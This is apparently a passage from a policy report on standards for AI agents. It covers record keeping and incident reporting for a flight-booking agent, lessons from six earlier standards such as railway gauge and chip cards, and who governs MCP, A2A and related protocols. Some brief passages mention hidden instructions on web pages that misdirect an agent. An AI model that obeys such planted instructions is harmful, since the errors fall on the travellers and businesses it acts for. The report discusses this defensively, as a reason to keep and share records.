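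*The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a competing individual draft, is aimed more directly at regulators. It proposes a package of records that a company could give an inspector as proof that its agents followed their declared intentions and escalated decisions to people. This version of the draft expired on 24 November.

### Logging duties in law

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The system's provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Under the European Commission's proposed postponement, these duties could start as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

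These duties wouldn't help the traveller, whose agent isn't high-risk. They also require much less than Kühlewind and Birkholz propose. A company can comply by keeping its own logs in its own format, with no identifier linking them to anyone else's. It must show them to the authorities on request, but the Act gives someone in a dispute with the company no general right to see them.

EU payment law comes closer to treating records as evidence. If a customer denies having authorised a payment, the payment company must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. The company's own record that somebody used the card is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. Kühlewind and Birkholz raise the same objection to an agent's record of itself. But the rule concerns the customer's authorisation, so it doesn't address whether an agent picked a sensible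 ticket.

Revised EU rules on defective products, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, let a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective, unless the company can show otherwise. These rules cover injuries, damaged property and lost data but not the price of a wrong ticket. A European traveller can also use data protection law to ask the agency and the airline for the personal data they hold about the traveller. The companies must normally respond within a month, though they may withhold parts that would reveal trade secrets.

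### Reporting incidents to others

Suppose the agency books 10,000 flights a day through ten airlines, and its agent picks the wrong cabin in 0.2% of cases. Each airline sees about two bad bookings a day from the agency, which look like ordinary customer mistakes. If the airlines combined their records, they would see about 600 a month, all from the same agent. No airline can find this pattern in its own records.

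A shared reporting system could collect such cases. A useful report would identify the agent's provider and version, the tools it was using, what went wrong and what stopped it. If hidden instructions on a web page caused the error, the report should include those instructions so that other providers can block them. It should also include receipts for the underlying records, because a competitor could otherwise damage the agency by inventing incidents.

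The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to tell the authorities about serious incidents, such as deaths or major damage to property, generally within 15 days and sometimes within two. The reports don't go directly to other companies that may be dealing with the same agent, and hundreds of wrongly booked tickets wouldn't count as a serious incident.

American aviation made people less reluctant to report failures by separating reports from punishment. Since 1976 NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, has collected pilots' reports of unsafe events and removed their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. An equivalent system for agents would need a similarly neutral host. The system would also have to withhold companies' names while still identifying the failing agent, which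 is what other companies most need to know.

### Cost and retention

Storage is a small part of the cost. If each booking produces eight records of one kilobyte, an agency with a million bookings a day adds 8 gigabytes daily. After six years it would hold about 17.5 terabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, a rough price for cloud storage, keeping those records would cost about $350 a month.

Keeping everything the agent read is more expensive. If the agent reads 20 web pages of 100 kilobytes each per booking, after six years the agency would hold about 4.4 million gigabytes and pay $88,000 a month, which is still only about 0.3 cents for each new booking. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest keeping a hash in the record and the content elsewhere. Somebody still has to keep the content, because an attacker who hid instructions in a page of airline reviews can delete them the next day, and they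 can't be recovered from a hash.

The larger costs come from changing every system to pass the trace identifier along, answering requests for old records, and removing other people's data from those records before handing them over. Companies also know that a well-kept record can be used against them in court.

Six months is often too short a time to keep records. A traveller who books in April for a December wedding may learn in November that the ticket can't be cancelled, and in England they could sue for breach of contract for up to six years. But a company that keeps every prompt for six years holds a detailed account of its customers' lives, including the medical condition or job interview that explained a trip. A sensible compromise would be to keep the short records for years and delete most full conversations within months, unless somebody opens a dispute.

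### Who may read them

An auditor can use the trace identifier to connect the records, but so can the airline and a hotel, as with any shared identifier. The list of earlier parties can reveal which agency found the customer, and the pattern of requests shows roughly how large the task was. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that operators of existing tracing systems use such data to profile accounts.

One proposal is to give each service a different identifier or encrypt the shared one so that only a chosen auditor can read it. A company could also replace the list of earlier parties with a meaningless code and keep the key in its own store. This protects customers and trade secrets, but if a travel agency, for example, holds the only key, an auditor can't link a traveller's request to the airline's sale without the agency's help.

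The companies could show an auditor they all accept more than they would show each other. To resolve the flight dispute, the auditor needs to know only whether the airline offered the agency an economy seat at 10:00:29. The airline could disclose that one record and prove that it belongs to the day's log without revealing its other sales. The agency might similarly let the auditor see its commission rates on condition that nobody passes them to the airline. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a way for authorised auditors to search the records but don't settle who authorises them.

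### Who would pay for the airline's record?

The airline has little reason to keep a record of the $340 seat offer, the record that matters most to the traveller, because it helps only the traveller. The agency's order already proves that the airline sold what the agency asked for. Unless required to do otherwise, companies will probably pay for records that help them defend themselves and let the others expire.

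One way to change this is to penalize companies for missing records. Suppose one booking in 2,000 leads to a dispute over the $560 difference in fares, and a company that can't produce its records automatically loses. Not keeping records would then carry an expected loss of 28 cents a booking, far more than storage costs. Deleting an embarrassing record would gain the agency nothing, because it would lose the dispute either way. Card networks could put this rule in their contracts for the purchases they handle, but legislators would have to impose it elsewhere. The rule wouldn't produce incident reports, which would need other funding.

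The rule would be hard on small sellers. A two-room guesthouse that takes bookings from agents by email may have done exactly what an agent asked and have only the email as proof. It would need a simpler standard of proof, or a booking service that keeps the records for it.

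## Lessons from earlier standards

Railways, phone companies and shops have all had to decide, as the airline does with its records, whether to pay for a shared system that partly benefits others. Some paid because their competitors agreed to do so on the same day. Others paid because a regulator ordered them to, or because they would otherwise have had to cover fraud losses. Six earlier standards, each backed by a different kind of pressure, give some idea of what might get the companies that deal with agents to pay too.

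### The South changes its railway gauge

In the early 1880s, nearly 70% of the railway track in the American South had rails 5 feet apart, while most of the rest of the country used 4 feet 8.5 inches. Trains could not run from one to the other, so where the tracks met, steam hoists lifted each car while workers swapped the wheels underneath. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, writes that this took only a few minutes per car, but a full train could wait much longer. The mismatched cars also damaged the track, had to run slowly and could tip over on curves.

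A railway could not solve this alone. One in the interior that converted its track would cut itself off from its neighbours, while one at the border would only move the break to the other end of its line. But most of the region's large railways belonged to a cartel, which had fixed freight prices since 1875, and in February 1886 its members committed to converting together. On 31 May and 1 June, workers moved one rail 3 inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. The share of Southern track compatible with the national standard rose from 29% in 1885 to 92% in 1887.

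Gross measured the effects with the cartel's records of freight on 52 routes from the North. The break in gauge had never affected steamships, so their traffic served as a comparison. Each break had cost about the same regardless of distance, so the change should have helped the railways most on short routes. As expected, their share of freight rose from 40% to 56% on the shorter routes, and the gain disappeared at about 700 miles. Total shipments grew no faster on short routes than on long ones, which means the railways took business from the steamships. They also kept the savings, because the cartel's prices hardly changed.

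Gross argues that the cartel helped because it gave the railways a place to agree and kept prices high enough to recover the expense. This is plausible, but nobody can observe what the South would have done without the cartel. Railways in other regions had already given up three other gauges by the early 1880s, so the cartel may have affected how soon the South changed gauge more than whether it did.

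A railway normally had to choose one gauge, but an airline can offer MCP, Poppy and an ordinary website at the same time. Agent protocols therefore don't need a single conversion day, and there is less pressure to settle on one protocol.

### TCP/IP and OSI

In the 1970s, computers from different manufacturers had trouble exchanging data. TCP/IP, which Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn described in 1973, came out of American military research. Its main rival was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a much more comprehensive plan that the world's standards bodies were developing. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost every government outside the United States opposed the internet as a non-standard American technology and favoured OSI. Even the US government required its agencies to buy OSI-compatible networks from August 1990. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013)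 says that the internet as we know it would never have appeared if OSI had worked.

By then TCP/IP had a long head start. ARPANET, a research network funded by the US military, had switched to it on 1 January 1983. Later that year, the University of California, Berkeley, included it in a version of the Unix operating system that universities could get cheaply. OSI's committees were still negotiating many specifications, and few finished products existed. The internet grew from 213 computers in August 1981 to 727,000 in January 1992, and in 1995 the US government stopped requiring OSI.

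TCP/IP had government support too, though people often describe its success over OSI as a victory of working software over official backing. The US military funded its development, and ARPANET's managers forced the 1983 switch by turning off the old protocol. The National Science Foundation then required TCP/IP on the network it built for universities. US government money and networks helped TCP/IP more than endorsements from many governments helped OSI. Some of OSI's work is still in use, since the format of today's website certificates began as part of its directory standard.

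Working software would give a proposed standard less of an advantage now than it gave earlier ones. Coding agents can turn a written specification into a program in days, and several competing proposals, including ANS, Poppy and x402, already have working software. An airline choosing between them would learn more from how many of its customers' agents use each one than from whether its software works.

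### Who pays for a counterfeit card

A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working card. A chip generates a new code each time, which makes a copy nearly useless. The chip specifications date from the 1990s, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (2015), American banks had until recently issued stripe cards almost exclusively. A chip helps only if the shop's terminal can read it, so neither banks nor shops gained much by switching first.

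Some governments ordered the switch to chip cards, but in the United States the card networks changed who paid for fraud. Until October 2015, the bank that issued the card normally covered counterfeit fraud in shops. After that, the shop paid if the card had a chip but the shop had no chip terminal. If both the bank and the shop had upgraded, or neither had, the bank still paid.

Suppose a shop without a chip terminal takes $1 million a year in debit card payments, and 9 cents in every $100 is counterfeit fraud, the 2015 rate on networks such as Visa and Mastercard. The shop could now lose up to $900 a year, which may be more than a terminal costs. Its risk would also grow as other shops upgraded, because thieves would look for the ones that hadn't.

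The rule spread the technology quickly. Fumiko Hayashi of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City reports that chip purchases rose from less than 5% of in-person card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022 for credit cards and ordinary debit cards. According to Visa figures reported by PYMNTS, the number of shop locations that accept chips grew from 392,000 to more than 3.5 million.

Fraud did not fall nearly as reliably. Hayashi's figures for debit cards, in cents per $100 of in-person spending, depend on the type of network:

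| Type of fraud | Networks that traditionally use PINs, 2015 | 2021 | Networks such as Visa and Mastercard, 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 3.2 | 1.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Lost or stolen cards | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.5 |

A chip without a PIN does not stop a thief from using a stolen card, and Visa, Mastercard and Discover dropped even the signature requirement in 2018. Many terminals also read the stripe if the chip fails, so thieves make counterfeit cards with deliberately damaged chips. In Australia and France, where customers normally enter a PIN, counterfeit fraud was about 0.1 cents per $100 in 2021.

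The rule also shifted more of the losses to shops. By 2021, shops were losing 7.9 cents per $100 to in-person fraud on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, compared with 4.3 cents for banks and 2.5 cents for cardholders. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) expected the jump in the shops' share to shrink as more shops bought terminals, but on these networks it had not done so by 2021.

Anyone can check whether a shop had a chip terminal, but it is much harder to tell whether an agent misunderstood its user. A similar rule for agents would therefore have to depend on something easier to check, such as whether the order came with a signed mandate. Card networks could impose such a rule on airlines, but they may have no contract with the agent provider.

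### A number for every company

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, regulators and its trading partners struggled to work out who owed what to whom. Lehman had many subsidiaries, and different databases identified them by different names and codes. Commercial identifiers such as Dun & Bradstreet's DUNS number existed, but none covered everyone, and their owners could restrict or charge for their use.

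In 2012 the G20 governments endorsed a common code for identifying companies, the legal entity identifier. Each 20-character code leads to a free public record of the company's name, address and, often, parent company. Competing organisations issue the codes for a fee and are supposed to recheck each record every year. A non-profit foundation, GLEIF, coordinates these organisations under the supervision of regulators.

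Regulation created most of the demand for codes, and most companies that no rule affects have not obtained one. Since 2018, for example, EU rules have in effect stopped investment firms from trading for a corporate client that has no code. Even so, A-Team Insight (2019) described adoption as relatively slow, with just over 1.4 million active codes in the middle of that year. By June 2026 there were more than 3.1 million, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026), which implies growth of about 12% a year. GLEIF attributes the recent growth in India, Latvia and Lithuania mainly to regulatory requirements.

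Many companies that get a code don't renew it. The overall renewal rate was 57.1%, according to GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026). A company that needed the code for a single transaction has little reason to pay again, but if it doesn't renew, nobody checks whether its record is still correct. If the booking agency linked its ANS registration to such a code, the traveller's agent would need to look at the date of the last check.

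Financial regulators could make this work because they already supervised the firms that would have to refuse a trade. No authority has comparable oversight of the agencies, airlines and software companies that deal with agents.

### Signed phone calls

Caller ID is easy to fake, so a scammer can display the number of a bank or a neighbour. The phone network's older signalling system, which dates from the 1970s, has no built-in way to verify the calling number. This is because its designers assumed that only trusted phone companies would use it, as Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robocalls*.

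American phone companies now sign calls under a standard called STIR/SHAKEN, which works much like Web Bot Auth:

1. The caller's phone company gives the call one of three ratings. An A means that it knows the customer and has confirmed that they may use the number. A B means that it knows only the customer. A C means that it can vouch for neither, usually because the call came from another network, such as one abroad.
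2. The company signs the number and the rating, and the signature travels with the call.
3. The recipient's phone company checks the signature. It uses the rating to help decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

Congress required the STIR/SHAKEN call-signing system in 2019, and large phone companies had to adopt it by 30 June 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). (China published a different standard in 2024.) Five years after the American deadline, only 54.8% of calls received by TransNexus' customers arrived with a signature, according to *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) by TransNexus, which sells call-signing services. Many calls still cross older equipment that can't carry a signature.

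The evidence on robocalls, which are automated calls with a recorded or artificial voice, is mixed. The FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) shows that Americans' complaints about robocalls fell by two-thirds, from 3.43 million in the 2021 fiscal year to 1.10 million in 2024, then rose by almost half to 1.60 million in 2025.

*Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) reports that robocalls increased after the STIR/SHAKEN mandate and reached 5.5 billion in October 2022. Altwlkany and colleagues give a monthly average of 2.56 billion for 2025, the highest since 2019. This figure is probably lower than the 2022 one because it leaves out wanted calls, such as appointment reminders. They conclude that STIR/SHAKEN has not been effective.

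The Congressional Research Service says only that the effect of call signing on the total number of robocalls is difficult to pinpoint, because the volume varies anyway. This conclusion is safer because complaints depend on how many people bother to complain, and what would have happened without signatures can't be determined from either set of figures. Spam has also grown in automated text messages, which phone companies don't have to sign. These increased from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023.

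The ratings do contain some information. In August 2026, TransNexus classed 7.8% of C-rated calls as robocalls, against 1.6% of A-rated ones. But the ten companies with the highest proportion of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the FCC, the American phone regulator, suggests this happens because phone companies earn money from traffic, which leads some not to look closely at where it comes from.

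The FCC cites an analysis in which 45 of the more than 10,000 phone companies in its database carried 90% of the problem calls. In August 2025 it removed nearly 1,400 companies from that database, so other phone companies must refuse their calls. Its proposal would make phone companies check the businesses that send them calls and would explicitly prohibit false ratings.

Agent providers would have the same conflict of interest if they vouched for their own customers, and they would be harder to discipline. A phone call has to pass through companies that the FCC can cut off, but an agent can contact the airline from any internet connection, so the airline would have to refuse unsigned requests itself.

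### robots.txt and Do Not Track

In 1994 Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed that websites post a file called robots.txt, listing the pages that crawlers should not visit. The alternative was to block crawlers one at a time. Large search engines generally obeyed the file, partly because they needed the sites' goodwill and sent them visitors in return. The IETF made it a formal standard only in 2022, and the text states that the file does not control access.

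AI companies have less reason to obey robots.txt, because they can use a site's text without sending it many readers. TollBit, which sells websites a way to charge crawlers, reported that AI bots ignored the file in about 13% of their requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% at the end of 2024.

Do Not Track was a browser setting that sent websites a request not to track the user from site to site. By 2012 the makers of the main browsers had added it or promised to, but advertisers preferred their own opt-out scheme and never agreed with privacy groups on what websites had to do when they received the request. When Microsoft turned the setting on by default, advertisers argued that it no longer reflected the user's choice. In a 2018 survey by DuckDuckGo, a search company, 23% of American adults said they had turned it on, although almost every site ignored it. The group writing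 the standard closed in January 2019.

A later signal, Global Privacy Control, is technically very similar, but California requires businesses to treat it as a valid request not to sell a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that was partly about its failure to honor the signal.

It is also unclear how voluntary signals apply to agents. A crawler collects pages for the company that runs it, but the traveller's agent visits the airline's website because a customer asked it to. Google tells website owners that its programs generally ignore robots.txt when they fetch a page at a user's request, so an airline can't rely on the file to keep such agents out.

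### What others could check

The six cases differ in what holdouts had to lose and in how easily others could detect false compliance:

| Standard | Cost of staying out | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway gauge | Delays and lost traffic | The distance between the rails | Little that mattered |
| TCP/IP | No direct access to the internet | Whether two computers could connect | Who was using the other computer |
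| Chip cards | Liability for counterfeit fraud | Whether the shop had a chip terminal | Whether the person paying owned the card |
| Legal entity identifier | Refused trades | Whether a company had a code | Whether its record was still correct |
| STIR/SHAKEN | Blocked calls or removal from the network | Whether a call had a valid signature | Whether the phone company knew the caller |
| robots.txt and Do Not Track | Usually nothing | Whether a known crawler fetched a listed page | What a site did with a visitor's data |

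Compatibility standards need little enforcement, because a train of the wrong gauge can't run and two computers with different protocols can't connect. But a phone call with a false A rating goes through as well as one with an accurate rating, until somebody investigates. Message formats such as MCP and A2A are like the railway gauge, while standards for identity, authority and records are more like the phone companies' ratings. The rapid spread of the messaging protocols is therefore weak evidence that these other standards will spread too.

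Penalties mostly led businesses to do what enforcers could check. Shops bought terminals and companies obtained codes, but fraud continued and records went out of date. If airlines demanded signed mandates, agent providers would probably supply them, including many that travellers had approved without reading. Somebody would also have to penalize bad mandates. Under STIR/SHAKEN, the FCC made its largest removals only four years after the main deadline.

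Old systems also gave people a way around the new ones. Thieves used the magnetic stripe on payment cards with damaged chips, and phone calls that passed through older equipment lost the digital signatures used to verify the caller's number. An agent without a valid credential can log in to an airline's website with the traveller's password. Shops can eventually stop accepting magnetic stripes, but this route is hard to close because people still need the website.

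The cases suggest two opposite mistakes about timing. The phone network and the internet both began among organisations that mostly trusted each other, and their designers left out ways to verify who was calling or connecting. Adding these later took decades, and for phone calls it required nearly every company along the route to upgrade. OSI's committees tried to specify almost everything before many people had used it. For agents, a reasonable compromise might be to reserve a place for identity and authority in every message now and let several schemes compete to fill it.

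Early choices can last a long time, even if they aren't the best. Gross notes that experts tend to prefer a railway gauge wider than 4 feet 8.5 inches because trains on it are faster and more stable and can carry more, but the narrower gauge already had the most track. TCP/IP's original addressing scheme allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers published a replacement in 1995, and 30 years later only about half of Google's users were connecting with it.

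The organisations that controlled a change often benefited most from it. The railways kept their savings, the banks passed much of their fraud losses to shops, and regulators got a code that companies pay for. TCP/IP, which prevailed over OSI, was an exception because no company owned it or could charge others for using it, so new businesses could build on it cheaply. If card networks or large agent providers set the terms for agents, the traveller may find booking easier without getting a cheaper ticket.

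### The limits of six examples

One case of each kind can't show how often an approach works. These cases are also ones people remember, which favors dramatic successes and failures over ordinary ones. The gauge change is easy to study partly because somebody bound and preserved the cartel's figures. Gross looked for similar data on earlier conversions and found none. Hardly anyone writes the history of a standard that a few engineers proposed and then dropped, or of a problem that companies solved without one.

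Each outcome also had several causes. TCP/IP had free software, government money and good timing, and nobody can test whether it would have succeeded if any one of them had been missing.

The lesson about lock-in may apply less to agents. Changing the gauge cost at least $1.2 million in 1886, or about $31 million in 2019 money, but the two agents in the Agora demonstration negotiated a format for 4.3 cents. If a coding agent can rebuild an airline's booking connection in a day, a poor early choice of format will do much less lasting damage. Still, easy translation between formats might not be enough everywhere. The railways' hoists took only minutes per car, yet the railways still paid to get rid of them. One smaller railway's conversion cost about 1.6 times what the breaks in gauge had directly cost it in a year, so it could expect to recover the money fairly soon.

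Easier switching could also help cheats. The FCC wants to deter expelled phone companies from coming back as new businesses. With AI agents, it would be faster to set up a new company website, new keys and a plausible history.

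## Who is setting agent standards

Who controls the standards for agents matters because the organisations that controlled earlier standards often benefited most from them. A specification usually becomes a standard in one of four ways: a single firm publishes it, companies run it together through an industry foundation, engineers write it at an open standards body, or a government requires it.

| Route | Example | Who decides | Who pays | Who can block a change |
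|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's specification | Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The firm | The firm | The firm |
| Industry foundation | Agentic AI Foundation | Paying members, and the people who run each project | Members, through fees | The board, or a project's leaders |
| Open standards body | IETF | Whoever takes part, once the chairs judge that they broadly agree | Participants' employers, sponsors and the non-profit Internet Society | A member of the steering group, until somebody answers the objection |
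| Government rule | The American call-signing law | Legislators or a regulator | Taxpayers and the companies that must comply | Courts and later legislatures |

Specifications often move from one standard-setting route to another as they grow, but the original firm may stay in charge. *AI Protocols*, an Internet-Draft from October 2025, described MCP as driven by Anthropic, A2A by Google and AGNTCY by Cisco, even though Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation four months earlier.

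### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) is a fund within the Linux Foundation that hosts open-source projects for building and connecting agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Block, the payments company behind Square, founded it on 9 December 2025. Anthropic contributed MCP, OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md (a format for instructions to coding agents), and Block contributed an agent called goose. The launch announcement lists 49 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). By 22 October 2026, the foundation had 305 members and ten projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

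A member's influence in the Agentic AI Foundation depends largely on what it pays. Eight platinum members pay $350,000 each for a guaranteed seat on the governing board, and no more platinum places are available. At launch they went to Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect somebody to represent them. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $95,000, depending mainly on how many people they employ. Universities, charities and government bodies can join free as associates, but without a vote or a board seat. NIST, the American standards agency, joined as an associate in October.

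The board controls the budget and has the final say on new projects, but a project first needs the support of more than half of a technical committee. Nalley (2026), who chairs the board and works for AWS, writes in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that each platinum member appoints one person to this committee, so five votes are enough. The eight platinum members, fewer than 3% of all members, therefore decide which projects the board considers. Anyone may watch the committee's meetings. As of February, one person, from Shopify, represented all the gold members on the board.

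The day after the launch, Melvin Carvalho wrote on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for web pages, that the AAIF "looks like a pay for access model". Joshua Cornejo (2025) replied that the W3C also charges membership fees, and that such fees mostly pay for staff. Both points are fair. The AAIF's fees buy influence over its budget and choice of projects, but a developer can propose a change to MCP without paying.

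Until this autumn, a project could join the AAIF only if companies already used it widely in production. Surtani (2026), the AAIF's chief technology officer, objects in *Catch Them Early* that this rule admitted only projects that had already succeeded. Surtani describes a new entry level, called Sandbox, for working software that has a named maintainer and either some outside interest or a credible case that people need it. To move up, a project must have two unrelated organisations using it in production and at least two contributing code over six months. If it hasn't applied to move up within a year, the committee discusses archiving it. Surtani argues that companies can easily agree to share control of a young project but fight over an established one. A lone developer who joins Sandbox gets a neutral home for the project but no funding.

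### Who can veto a change to MCP

MCP's governance changed little when the project joined the AAIF. It had adopted its governance rules in July 2025, while it still belonged to Anthropic, and Model Context Protocol (2025) announced at the transfer that the rules would stay the same. The Linux Foundation does not set the protocol's technical direction.

Under the Model Context Protocol's rules, anyone can submit a proposal, and the core maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. Two lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the rules themselves, and these changes need the approval of two-thirds of the core maintainers and of the Linux Foundation's legal entity for projects.

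Both lead maintainers of MCP work for Anthropic. They are David Soria Parra, who helped create the protocol, and Den Delimarsky, whose promotion Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in April. Maintainers hold their seats as individuals, so either could change employers and keep their seat, and the core maintainers include employees of AWS and OpenAI. But for now, two employees of one agent provider can veto any change to a protocol that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot also use. If airlines wanted every MCP request to name the customer, they would have to persuade these two people.

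The licence lets anyone copy the specification and start a rival version, which limits the lead maintainers' power. But a rival would start without MCP's thousands of servers, so a veto would have to be very unpopular to make companies leave.

Competitors have worked together under this arrangement. In January, OpenAI and Anthropic combined OpenAI's software with a community project to make MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools display forms and charts inside a conversation. Nalley attributes this cooperation to MCP's move to a neutral foundation. The move may have helped, but OpenAI was using MCP before it.

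### A2A's eight companies

In June 2025, Google transferred A2A to a new Linux Foundation project formed with AWS, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*, 2025). IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A that August. A year later, Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that the project would move into the AAIF, alongside MCP.

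Under the rules A2A had before that move, those seven companies and IBM each appointed one employee to a steering committee. Most decisions needed a majority of the members present, and four members made a quorum, so three companies could in principle decide a question. No company had a veto, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a seat. The rules also called for a permanent way of choosing the committee, such as elections, to start 18 months after the project began, which would be this month, unless the committee picked another date.

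The AAIF describes the governance of both A2A and MCP as neutral, but the arrangements are very different. Google gave up the power to make decisions about A2A alone, while Anthropic's employees can still at least veto decisions about MCP on their own.

The Linux Foundation also hosts ANS, AGNTCY and the x402 Foundation. Having a single host can make it easier to keep these projects compatible, but a mistake in that host's rules could affect most of the leading protocols at once.

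### What the standards bodies have finished

Most of the older standards bodies' finished work was not designed for AI agents, even though agents depend on it:

| Body | Finished work that agents can use | Work on agents still in progress |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | OAuth and the SCITT architecture | Web Bot Auth |
| W3C | Verifiable credentials and decentralised identifiers | Reports by community groups, which are not W3C standards |
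| OpenID Foundation | OpenID Connect | Identity for agents, the subject of a white paper in October 2025 |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | The format of website certificates | Early work in its study groups |
| NIST | A concept paper on agents' identity and authority | A practice guide and a demonstration project |
| CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies | General technical standards | Standards to support the EU's AI Act |

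People take part in the IETF as individuals, mostly through free mailing lists. Companies cannot become members or buy votes. Working group chairs look for "rough consensus", which means they check whether the group has answered every serious objection instead of counting hands. A steering group then reviews the document. This process makes it hard for one large company to win by bringing more employees, but a determined minority can delay a standard.

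*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) finds less duplication between the IETF and the W3C than the number of groups suggests. For example, one IETF group is writing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content. It does not cover enforcement, and it leaves identifying crawlers to Web Bot Auth. An airline may need both, one to state its wishes and the other to find out who is ignoring them. The proposed AUDIT work on records would be separate from both.

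Some of the apparent overlap comes from vocabulary. In the draft *Agent Protocol Dimensions*, Foroughi (2026) notes that a request for "cross-domain support" can cover several problems. One engineer may want messages to reach another company's servers, while another may want that company to accept the sender's credentials. Foroughi tries to sort such requests by the software layer that should handle them.

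The W3C and the OpenID Foundation are between the IETF and the AAIF in how open they are to non-members. The W3C charges organisations according to their size and country, and its members review a specification before it becomes a standard. Its community groups are free and open to anyone. The OpenID Foundation lets non-members join its working groups if they sign a patent agreement, but its members vote on the final text.

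### National and international programmes

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, promotes American influence in international standards bodies, encourages open-source protocols, and funds research on agents' security and identity. NIST can't order an airline or an agent provider to adopt its guidance, but the guidance tends to spread because federal agencies follow it and write it into contracts. NIST has also joined the AAIF without voting rights, so it can contribute expertise while companies make the decisions.

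The EU started with law. The AI Act sets out what a high-risk system must achieve, and the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards that companies could follow to show they comply. National standards bodies vote on the texts. They cover topics such as record keeping and human oversight, but not how an agent identifies itself to a website. The standards fell well behind schedule, which the Commission gave as one reason for proposing to postpone the high-risk rules.

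Another European law, which may matter more to the traveller, requires each EU country to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Many banks and large online platforms will later have to accept it. The traveller could use it to prove their name or age to an airline. The wallet wouldn't by itself show that an agent had permission to buy a ticket, but it would give other schemes a government-backed identity to build on.

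China has been more willing to prescribe a format. Since September 2025, online services there have had to label AI-generated content, and a compulsory national standard specifies how, including the data hidden inside the file. Chinese companies also take part in the American-led groups. Huawei and Ant Group are gold members of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), and Alibaba contributed a project in October. According to the AAIF's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei uses A2A to connect its phones' built-in assistant to agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect this way. At least for message formats, the two countries' companies haven't split over which standards to use.

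The ITU is a United Nations agency with more than 190 member governments. Companies can pay to join its technical work, but governments make the final decisions, and a single government can block approval of a standard that affects regulation. ITU standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. The ITU is the only body here that gives poorer countries formal equality with richer ones, but companies building agents have little reason to wait for 190 governments to agree.

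### Edwards's adoption comparison

Counts of members or supporters don't show which protocols people use. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) instead compared software downloads, code changes and GitHub stars, which developers use to bookmark projects, as of 19 November 2026. It found that the most publicized specifications were often not the most used. Developers have largely settled on MCP for access to tools and A2A for communication between agents, but identity and delegation have many competing schemes, with none clearly ahead.

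Edwards runs two companies that sell identity technology, Authrty and cheqd, so it suits him to report that the identity market is still open. But he also reports, against his interest, that the most downloaded identity scheme is Web Bot Auth, which doesn't use the decentralised identifiers and credentials that cheqd works with.

The projects' own figures strongly support the finding about MCP. Monthly downloads of its main software kits rose from 97 million in December 2025 to close to half a billion this year. The evidence for A2A is weaker. In April, the Linux Foundation counted over 150 supporting organisations and more than 22,000 stars, but neither figure measures messages between agents. The project's page at the Agentic AI Foundation shows 6,198 stars, apparently for the latest year, down 70% from the year before. This may only mean that most interested developers had already found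 it. Google, Microsoft and AWS have all built A2A into their cloud services, so it is probably the leading protocol for its job, but it is unclear how much work agents pass to each other through it.

Downloads are also a poor measure of Web Bot Auth's success, because a site can install the software to check signatures even when hardly any agents sign their requests, as was the case at the end of 2025.

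On 22 November, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) relayed a report that AI rivals were working together on agent protocols. Some of this cooperation was already public. A month earlier, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had accepted projects from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba on the same day. One of them, OpenAI's Open Responses, is a common format for sending requests to different companies' models. Like MCP and A2A, it connects software, and it doesn't address whether an airline can trust the agent that sends a request.

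### Who should decide

The case for letting industry go first is that nobody knew in advance what agents would need. A2A reached a stable version eleven months after its announcement, and Eon discovered only by using it that the protocol had no standard place for the identity of the person making a request. A regulator who had fixed the format in 2025 would probably have left this out too, and correcting a regulation takes longer than releasing a new version of a protocol.

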